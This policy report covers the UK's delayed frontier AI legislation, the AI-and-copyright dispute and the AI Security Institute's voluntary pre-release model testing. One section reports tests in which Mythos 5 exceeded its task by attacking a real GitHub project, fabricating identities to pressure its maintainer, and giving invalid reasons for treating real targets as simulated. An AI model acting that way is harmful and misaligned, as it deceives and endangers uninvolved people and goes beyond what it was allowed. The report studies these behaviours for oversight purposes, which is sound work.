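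Shami Chakrabarti raised a more specific objection, reminding Narayan that three regulators had just told her committee that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product. Narayan offered AISI's early work with developers as the remedy, but AISI cannot refuse a product either. It is also unclear what became of the assessments Kyle said he had requested, since nearly fifteen months later Narayan could not speak for regulators outside his department.

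Ministers could partly agree with Kidron, who thought that an AI Act should regulate the uses of AI in health, education, transport and other fields, but not the technology itself. She did not think this excused doing nothing, and she suspected that the industry had "captured" the political will to act. The dispute over sector regulators has little bearing on the frontier bill, because one can accept that hospitals and schools need different rules and still want somebody to test the underlying model before its release.

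Ministers also say that the technology moves too fast for legislation. Narayan told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming, and pointed to sandboxes as a way of adapting rules over time. This is a fair argument against writing technical details into an Act, where only Parliament can change them. The usual solution is to put the duty in the Act and the details in secondary legislation. DSIT's own sketch of February 2024 proposed thresholds that officials could update.

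A harder problem is that the developers are based abroad. In July 2026 Narayan argued that no country, at least outside the United States, had used a statute to obtain models before release. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access by building expertise the companies found useful. He asked why the government should give up a method that was working. He added that Chinese developers were openly releasing very capable models beyond the reach of British law, so Britain had to strengthen its defences and could not rely on containing the technology. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more cooperation between countries in testing new models, according to the Cyprus Mail.

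Narayan is right that no British law can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. But Labour's promise concerned the companies that build the most powerful models, and most of those whose models AISI tests want to sell to British customers. A law can impose duties on companies that do so, wherever they are based, as the EU AI Act does for general-purpose models offered in the EU. The companies are also somewhat less foreign than Narayan suggested. He told MPs in July that none of them was British by incorporation or by where it trained its models, but in February he had boasted that many of the people behind Google's Gemini models worked at DeepMind in King's Cross. And if AISI's access to models is as tenuous as he says, that is a reason to secure it by law. Narayan did not rule this out, saying that a statutory footing might at some point be "a helpful improvement".

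His view of the risks also changed during the year. In February he welcomed a shift in the international debate from what he called abstract, very long-term questions to harms that people were already experiencing. He described the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, which led to AISI's access to models, as "a very insular, elite conversation". In July he called the dangers of advanced AI the most important set of risks facing the country. He had little reason to press for a frontier bill in February, when he thought frontier risk was distant, and this may explain his evidence that month better than any theory of regulation.

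The official case, that AISI made a statute unnecessary, does not explain the whole delay. That argument came from Narayan, who took office in September 2025, after the first short bill and its replacement had both slipped. Ministers did not use it to justify the postponements of 2025. They were still promising legislation then, and Vallance told peers that the government was "preparing a consultation on AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

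### Time, attention and turnover

Sympathetic Labour voices tend to blame overload. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article by a supporter of the bill, attributed the lack of progress to "competing priorities". DSIT had plenty to do in the months when it was supposed to be writing the short bill. Kyle was rebuilding the department around a new centre for government digital services and bringing in staff from elsewhere in Whitehall. He told MPs that he had commissioned three reports in his first week; none was about frontier safety. His department's data bill was in the Lords, where he said peers had tabled 230 amendments. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* later described the data bill's passage as protracted, with AI and copyright dominating its final stages.

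There is no public evidence that DSIT asked for a place in the programme and was refused, or that officials had no one to draft the bill, so it is not clear that a lack of time stopped it. The government found time for other AI measures, including the powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Bill. Parliament evidently also had room for a government bill that would allow regulatory sandboxes, which could relax the rules for AI companies. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told Byrne's committee in July 2026 that he expected AI to feature heavily in these sandboxes.

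Changes of minister explain less of the delay than one might expect. Kyle was technology secretary for the first fourteen months, when the short bill was delayed, then expanded and delayed again. Kendall had about eight months between her appointment and the King's Speech of May 2026, enough for a consultation if Kyle had left a draft. But City AM found on her arrival that the government had not published one. Burnham's takeover in July 2026 caused upheaval, but the King's Speech had already omitted the bill. Narayan, who became AI minister when Kendall replaced Kyle, kept the brief under Burnham.

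Overload explains the delay in the summer of 2026 better than the delay since, because AI now has the government's attention. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street announced that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He still gave no date for legislation.

Neither Parliament nor public opinion was an obstacle. Labour won a Commons majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, enough to pass a bill despite a united opposition and a substantial rebellion. By convention, peers do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, although they can amend and delay it. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had joined ControlAI's call for tighter rules. In YouGov polling cited by City AM, nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and three-quarters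 wanted AISI to have statutory powers.

Ministers never tested that support by putting a bill to a vote. Decisions within the government held up the bill, and Breese reported that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. A consultation paper would have taken no time in the Commons, yet the one that ministers promised "shortly" in January 2025 had not appeared by early December 2026.

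## What happened when the bill was widened to cover copyright?

In June 2025 the press reported that ministers would add copyright to the AI bill. Peers had just defeated the government on the subject four times in under a month. The dispute is about how developers obtain the text, images and music they train on, and whether they should pay for them. It is older than the frontier AI bill and has little to do with dangerous models.

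### Why training raises a copyright question

A developer needs billions of items to train a large model and takes many of them from the internet. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the developer makes copies when it assembles the collection, downloads it and converts it into a form the model can process. A copyright owner can forbid copying, so a developer working in Britain needs a licence unless a legal exception applies. Some developers have relied on the exceptions for temporary copies and for data mining in non-commercial research, but a company training a commercial model will struggle to meet the conditions.

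Copyright law also applies only within national borders, and large developers usually train their main models in the United States, where they argue that training is "fair use". A British novelist may therefore have no claim under British law over copies made there, while a small British company that cannot afford to train overseas has to follow that law. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, but the High Court still had to decide whether a model trained abroad could itself be an infringing copy once it reached Britain. The court accepted that it could in principle, but found no evidence that Stability's image generator contained copies of any relevant works. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

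The Conservatives had already tried to settle the matter. After consulting in 2021, they decided to allow data mining of copyrighted works for any commercial purpose without letting owners opt out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). They abandoned the plan after intense lobbying by the creative industries, almost two years before Labour made its own attempt, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*.

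### The opt-out plan of December 2024

Labour opened a ten-week consultation on 17 December 2024. The UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out four options: leave copyright law unchanged; require a licence for all AI training, even by firms that trained abroad and sold their services in Britain; permit data mining for any purpose with few or no restrictions; or permit data mining unless the copyright owner objected.

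Ministers preferred the last of these, which would let a developer copy any work it had lawful access to, such as a page on the open web or an article in a journal it subscribed to. An owner who objected could reserve the rights with a signal that software can read, and the developer would then need a licence. Developers would also have to be more open about their training material, and ministers said they would not introduce the exception without these safeguards. EU law already had a similar exception.

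The plan depended on a signal that did not yet work well. The most widely used one, robots.txt, is a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. Ministers admitted that it applies to whole sites, not individual works, and that it does not let an owner accept search engines while refusing generative AI. A signal on a photographer's own site also does not protect a copy of the picture posted by somebody else. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, called the proposed measures "entirely untested and unevidenced".

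Many creators also objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that copyright rests on permission and that an opt-out assumes consent nobody has given. Others feared the plan would hurt the licensing market, since few developers would pay for work they could legally use for free. Several large developers disliked the plan because they thought the exception would achieve little if opting out became easy, and OpenAI complained that it might have to recheck its data before every training run.

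The government received 11,520 responses. Of online respondents, 88 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 3 per cent chose the government's option, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Creative organisations had mobilised their members and more than 3,000 responses followed templates, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Most respondents from the technology sector, including AI developers, favoured either the government's option or the broad exception with no opt-out. Most from the creative industries strongly opposed the government's option, so the plan had failed as a compromise.

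At this stage ministers were treating copyright and frontier safety as separate projects. They mentioned their commitment to legislate on the most powerful models in the consultation paper, but only in a paragraph on how they were helping the AI sector. They thought copyright would probably need legislation too.

### The fight over the data bill

Peers acted before the results were in. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which Labour had largely inherited from the Conservatives, was already in Parliament, and the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron used it to argue for creators. She wanted AI companies to tell owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them, because owners who do not know about the copying can neither sue nor sell a licence. She was not asking for new rights. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI and copyright* quotes her objection that creators should not have to "build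 AI for free with our work, and then rent it back".

Labour had been sympathetic in opposition. Kidron had proposed a copyright amendment to a Conservative bill in January 2024, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had hoped that the bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". By 2025 Jones was the minister resisting Kidron's amendments in the Lords. Kidron reminded her of the remark on 2 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

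The Lords first added a full transparency regime with enforcement powers, and the government removed it in the Commons in March 2025. In early May, MPs voted 287 to 88 against restoring it. Peers then voted 272 to 125 to put transparency requirements back, as Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* reported. The Commons rejected that amendment on 14 May, and the only reason it gave was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds", according to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. By convention the Commons has the last word on public money, and MPs don't have to give any other reason once its chair rules that a Lords amendment affects spending.

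Kidron returned with a weaker version, which would have let ministers vary the duty by company size and finish reviewing the consultation first. Peers passed it on 19 May by 287 to 118. MPs rejected it three days later on the same financial ground, although several of them did not see how an amendment that used the word "may" required any spending. In June peers asked only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill on transparency. MPs refused that too, and on 4 June peers insisted on it.

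This put the whole data bill at risk, because a bill falls if both Houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative. The government had warned peers of this that day and argued that a draft bill was "not a plan to solve the problem" and could delay reform, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons offered substitute amendments on 10 June, and the Lords gave way the next day. The data bill received Royal Assent on 19 June.

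The result was that ministers had to write reports. Section 136 of the Act gave them nine months, until 18 March 2026, to publish a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. They had to make proposals on technical controls, developers' access to data, disclosure of training material, licensing and enforcement, and to address systems developed abroad. A companion section required an economic assessment of the four options by the same date. If the two documents were not ready within six months, ministers had to report their progress to Parliament.

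Kidron's campaign had some effect on these terms. Ministers had originally allowed themselves twelve months. They did not concede the shorter deadline, the progress report and the sections on enforcement and overseas models until June. But the Act did not require any company to disclose its training data or the government to legislate.

### Kyle's "comprehensive" bill

According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Peter Kyle told the Commons on 22 May that he regretted that the consultation had collided with the data bill and that, by naming a preferred option, he had appeared to take sides. He had believed that an opt-out might bring the two sides together but now accepted that it would not. Instead, he promised expert working groups, followed by "a comprehensive set of legislative measures".

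Kyle argued that Kidron's amendment dealt with one part of the problem, contained no enforcement powers and would leave future ministers to use its powers however they liked. He also insisted that the data bill did "not mention AI or copyright". This was wrong, because his own minister, Chris Bryant, had added both to the bill's formal title two weeks earlier, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. Kyle's claim that the bill did nothing to weaken copyright law was better supported.

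It is less clear that Kyle was promising to put frontier safety in the same bill. Nobody in that debate mentioned frontier models, testing or AISI. A Labour MP asked him when the government would introduce "the promised AI and IP Bill", but Kyle gave no date, saying he could not announce the legislative programme. The evidence that the testing duty and copyright would share a bill comes mainly from the Guardian's report of 7 June, which also said the bill would be at least a year late. Three days earlier, the government had told peers that promising a draft bill on transparency might slow reform.

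A government could regulate frontier AI and update copyright law separately. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a flexible new regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. They also listed copyright, along with discrimination and AI agents, among the areas where existing legal frameworks needed updating.

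### What the government published in 2026

Work on copyright moved slowly after the data bill passed. Ministers held round-table meetings in July and September 2025, but the technical working groups did not meet until late November and early December, six months after Kyle announced them. Meanwhile, a taskforce of about 80 officials read the consultation responses, because the government had promised that a human would read every one. Ministers published the progress statement on 15 December.

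Ministers met the deadline of 18 March 2026, but wrote that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward" and did not choose another option. The SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* described the result as a "lack of an approach". Ministers said they would not reform copyright law until they were confident that the changes would serve both the economy and the public, and acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to do it.

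The government's stated reasons were strong opposition and weak evidence. Officials could not predict how many copyright owners would opt out. If most did, developers would still need licences for the works they most wanted, and if few did, creators would lose much of the market. Officials also could not say whether an exception would bring much investment, because companies could keep training in the United States or elsewhere. More than 70 copyright cases against AI developers had reportedly begun in American courts, and ministers wanted to see how the law developed abroad.

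The government agreed that creators would benefit from knowing more about training data, the issue that had caused the trouble in the Lords. It proposed to work with industry on best practice, which might inform "any future potential legislation". It would not intervene in the licensing market for now. Its firmest proposal was to remove copyright protection from computer-generated works without a human author, which matters little to frontier developers. It also planned to explore protection against digital imitations of a person's face or voice, and Osborne Clarke expected a consultation on that in the summer.

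Two months before the King's Speech of May 2026, ministers therefore had no copyright policy to put in a bill. A comprehensive bill would have needed either a copyright section they had not designed or new powers to decide the policy later, an approach Kyle had criticised when Kidron proposed it.

### Did copyright help the bill or hold it back?

There is a reasonable case that adding copyright helped the bill. Frontier safety had a few committed supporters in Parliament and one sentence in a King's Speech, while copyright had large majorities in the Lords, famous musicians, thousands of consultation responses and an industry that the government valued at £124.8 billion a year. Ministers could ignore calls for a testing duty, but in May 2025 they had to answer questions about copyright almost weekly. A bill covering both might have turned that pressure to AISI's benefit as well.

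Little in the record of 2025 and 2026 supports this. Kidron's allies wanted transparency at once, in the data bill, and saw a later bill as a way of putting them off. The chair of the Commons culture committee told Kyle that future legislation would come too late for many creative workers. The government did put copyright on its agenda, with statutory deadlines, working groups and an impact assessment, but frontier safety got none of these.

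The opposite view is that ministers tied a testing duty that was almost agreed to a copyright dispute they could not settle. The companies had already accepted testing as a voluntary commitment, and Kyle had said he would not change its content. But the same companies had much to lose on copyright. Technology firms wanted any openness about training data to be high-level and led by industry, while creators wanted binding rules. Ministers had warned in December 2024 that a strict licensing rule covering models trained abroad might keep some of the most capable ones out of Britain. Combining the two subjects gave developers a reason to oppose a bill they might otherwise have tolerated.

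The timing fits this view from June 2025 onwards. The Guardian reported the wider scope and the extra year together, and the copyright part was not ready when that year ended. But the widening cannot explain the earlier delays. The short bill missed its first date, before Christmas 2024, when the copyright consultation had only just opened. It slipped again in February 2025, more than three months before the reported widening, and the press blamed that delay on the Trump administration, not copyright. "Almost agreed" is also a generous description, since no draft has come to light.

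Copyright might have entered the bill even if ministers had kept it narrow. The data bill began with no provision on AI training, yet the parliamentary authorities allowed peers to add one, and Kidron said the clerks had raised no difficulty. A bill placing duties on the developers of large language models would have been a more obvious target for such amendments, and the same peers would probably have proposed them if ministers had introduced the short bill in spring 2025. This would have been a sensible reason to combine the subjects, though no minister is known to have given it. Because the dispute could have delayed a narrow bill too, the claim that widening the bill caused the delay is weaker.

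Events after March 2026 are a better test of whether copyright was holding up the bill. The government had by then decided to postpone copyright reform, so it could have gone back to the short bill. Ministers did work on compulsory pre-release testing, apparently without copyright attached, but that work lapsed too. The comparison is imperfect because the prime minister changed in July. Still, if copyright had been the main obstacle, the government should have published at least a consultation paper on testing after postponing the reform.

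Adding copyright probably delayed the bill for the year from June 2025, and gave ministers a respectable reason for publishing nothing in that time. It did not cause the earlier delays, and separating the two subjects did not revive the bill. The lost year may matter more than it seemed to at the time, because the May 2026 programme did not include an AI bill and Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

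## What does the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing achieve, and where does it fail?

AISI can measure a new model's capabilities within days of the developer's announcement, and it has published results that embarrassed the companies it depends on. But it tests only what those companies choose to give it. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested.

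### A research team without legal powers

Parliament has never passed an Act about AISI, which is a team inside a government department, so ministers can change its name, job and place in government by announcement, and have done so. When Kyle renamed it in February 2025, he told the Commons that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Yet a year earlier, DSIT had used hidden bias in a recruitment tool as its example of a fault that only a model's developer could fix. AISI's testing therefore covers only part of what a frontier law might have covered.

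Three months after Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In 2025 the institute put its core funding at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, many of them from AI companies and universities. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. This is generous for a government research team, and few other countries have anything like it. In a written answer in April 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base about risks to inform government decisions. The institute has no authority over developers, so a bad test result has no legal consequence for them.

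### What the companies agreed to

AISI's access to models began with public promises. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, joined governments in supporting tests of new models before and after release.

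The public text from Bletchley is the British chair's summary of what the participants had agreed. It does not specify which models would be tested, when developers would hand them over or how long testers would have. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, read it as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. A company could equally read it as a general willingness to cooperate.

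The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more detailed. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework. The promises are demanding, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed within them.

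The Seoul text is much looser on outside testing. Under it, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. An American company could therefore keep the commitments without ever giving the UK institute a model to test.

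AISI also has separate agreements with individual developers. The government has published memorandums of understanding with several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These cover AI in public services, investment in Britain and security research, and they create no legal duties. The detailed terms of AISI's model testing are not known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a developer must give, whether it can object to publication, or what happens if the two sides disagree about a risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differ.

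### How AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview

Voluntary testing can give AISI access to models that the public cannot use. In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic let selected companies use Mythos to repair their own software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

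Developers normally give AISI remote access to a model and keep the underlying files themselves. They may also switch off some safeguards for tests of dangerous abilities, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to help.

AISI started with short exercises in which the model had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them. These exercises test particular skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine many skills without losing track.

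AISI therefore also used a simulated attack on a company network, which it calls The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to taking complete control of it, and the later steps depend on what the attacker learns in the earlier ones. AISI estimated that a human expert would take about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

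Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

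AISI passes its test findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The developer may include the findings in the safety document it publishes with its model, or AISI may publish them itself. Narayan told MPs in July that the institute also shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that they can protect critical infrastructure. He had written in March that AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models, according to Parallel Parliament.

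In this case AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The findings did not prevent a release, because Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model. But they gave banks, hospitals and other governments an account of the model's abilities that did not come from the company selling it. Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

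### The July tests that went wrong

AISI's work has also uncovered behaviour it had not been asked to look for. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity challenges on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards and access to the live internet. On 4 August it reported that the models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026). Mythos 5 accounted for most of those 10 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

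In the worst case, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

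Anthropic pointed out that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and had set no specific limits on how they should use the internet. The criticism is fair, and AISI bears some responsibility for exposing strangers to the test. But the test conditions do not fully explain the model's behaviour. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent.

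AISI's researchers repeated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other providers, so AISI saw a wider problem, whereas Anthropic's comparison had set one model apart.

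This episode is evidence against the objection that a voluntary testing body will be reluctant to criticise companies whose goodwill it needs. Within weeks, AISI published an account that reflected badly on both Anthropic and AISI's own precautions, and it followed this with a technical report in October. Anthropic said it was working closely with the institute on the investigation. But four weeks after AISI's disclosure, Anthropic released its next Mythos model without giving it to AISI. Nobody has produced evidence that the two are connected.

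### Access granted, delayed and refused

Complaints about access began soon after the institute was founded. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, its last report before the 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Computer Weekly noted that the suggestions came from Politico. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

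The trade press reported this as more certain than it was. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, stated as fact that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, but the committee had not established which developers had withheld what. No government is known to have published the list of names the MPs wanted, and without it the public cannot check either account. Access improved later in the year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024.

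The next dispute concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and took more than a month to publish detailed safety results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including Beeban Kidron, signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping the commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but said it had shared the model only after the release.

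The parliamentarians' complaint about the delay in publishing was well founded. Their complaint about the timing of AISI's test has weaker support in the Seoul text, which asks companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google did fall short of the pre-release testing that Bletchley was supposed to bring. Neither text appoints anyone to rule on the complaint, and Google suffered no penalty.

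On 12 June 2026 the American government barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. According to Parallel Parliament, a British minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. The statement did not settle whether AISI could go on testing them.

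AISI's early access had also been brief. Charlie Maynard told Narayan at the July hearing that AISI had produced only interim results on the two models from a compressed testing period. He said it had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers may keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until release, so test results from an earlier version may not apply to the one customers receive. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but did not directly address either example.

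Other countries were uneasy too. Delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked Washington for earlier information before it took similar action, according to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Chi Onwurah, warned that month in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to such technologies "at the whim of its partners".

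The warning looked well founded by September. Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that American testers had received the model and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. Ruberry (2026) also reported the story on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that neither the government nor Anthropic had disclosed whether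 AISI would receive Mythos 5.1 later.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote in a letter to Liam Byrne that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke to the company daily and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. His account makes the refusal look less like a snub to Britain in particular, but leaves unclear why Anthropic excluded organisations outside the US and whether AISI had asked for an exception.

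Byrne (2026) had already written to de Zoete on 7 September to complain that his committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. No statute required AISI to account to MPs, or the companies to account to AISI.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. Yet AISI had tested Astra before its release three weeks earlier. This fits the policy if American authorities had finished testing Astra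 first, but nobody has publicly confirmed the order.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new flagship. He said ministers had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. Google had announced Argon on 30 September and limited it to vetted cybersecurity experts, while voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. AISI was therefore testing the model before its general release but after some customers had access.

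Narayan did not name the other models, leaving open whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. He suggested the access might not last, saying that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

| Model | Released or announced | AISI's access | Who said so |
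|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed models | By spring 2024 | Some developers reportedly gave none before release | Politico, taken up by MPs |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Late 2024 | Before release, with the US institute | The two institutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | After release | Google, to TIME |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Granted; findings out in six days | The Star |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Before release, for a short period | A minister in the Lords; Maynard on the length |
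| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None before release | De Zoete, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Before release | De Zoete and the Cabinet Office |
| Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld until US testing | Unnamed sources, to Politico |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | During restricted release | Narayan |

### Would a legal power have done better?

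Voluntary testing has given AISI much closer access than a bare duty to submit a finished model would, so ministers have a stronger defence of it than critics sometimes allow. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, eWeek reports, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have let AISI work with weakened safeguards. A company acting only under compulsion could submit just the finished model on the last permitted day. A well-drafted law could require early versions and reduced safeguards, but it could not specify how readily a company's engineers help when testers have questions.

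Voluntary testing is also fast. AISI built a simulated network attack, tested Mythos Preview on it and published the results without a consultation or a code of practice. Its testers find weaknesses that the companies have missed, which supports Narayan's claim that Britain has access to the models because of its technical capability. Nobody has refuted that claim for the period up to summer 2026.

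That explanation fits the refusals since then less well. AISI was no less capable in September than in April, when it was the only foreign government body to receive Mythos Preview. The US government's attitude had changed, and perhaps Anthropic's had too. Expertise is less likely to persuade a company to share a model when the company's own government has asked it to wait.

A British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. If de Zoete's account is right, no organisation outside the United States had the model. A law requiring tests before a developer offers a model in Britain would not have applied to one that nobody in Britain could use. A law covering any frontier model, wherever the developer released it, would have set Parliament against an American company acting within the United States, and Britain would have struggled to enforce it.

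The case is different for models that go on sale in Britain. If Parliament had required AISI to test these models before sale, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose in September between delaying their British launch and persuading the White House to let AISI test the models. Either would have been awkward, and the White House might have refused. But the companies would have had a commercial reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, which a voluntary agreement does not give them. The drawback is that British customers might have waited weeks for products that Americans were already using.

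AISI lacks more than the power to compel access. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Narayan conceded in July that Britain could not stop a release. His argument that it cannot contain Chinese models either is a good reason to invest in defences, but it does not justify leaving Britain without the power to stop a company from selling a dangerous model there.

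Anthropic and OpenAI have instead promised to act on safety warnings. On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by de Zoete and senior officials, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies produced convincing evidence that it was unsafe. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company would investigate such a warning immediately and, as long as it controlled the model, could halt deployment or training or decline to release it. Both said their companies do not always control models that other firms host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

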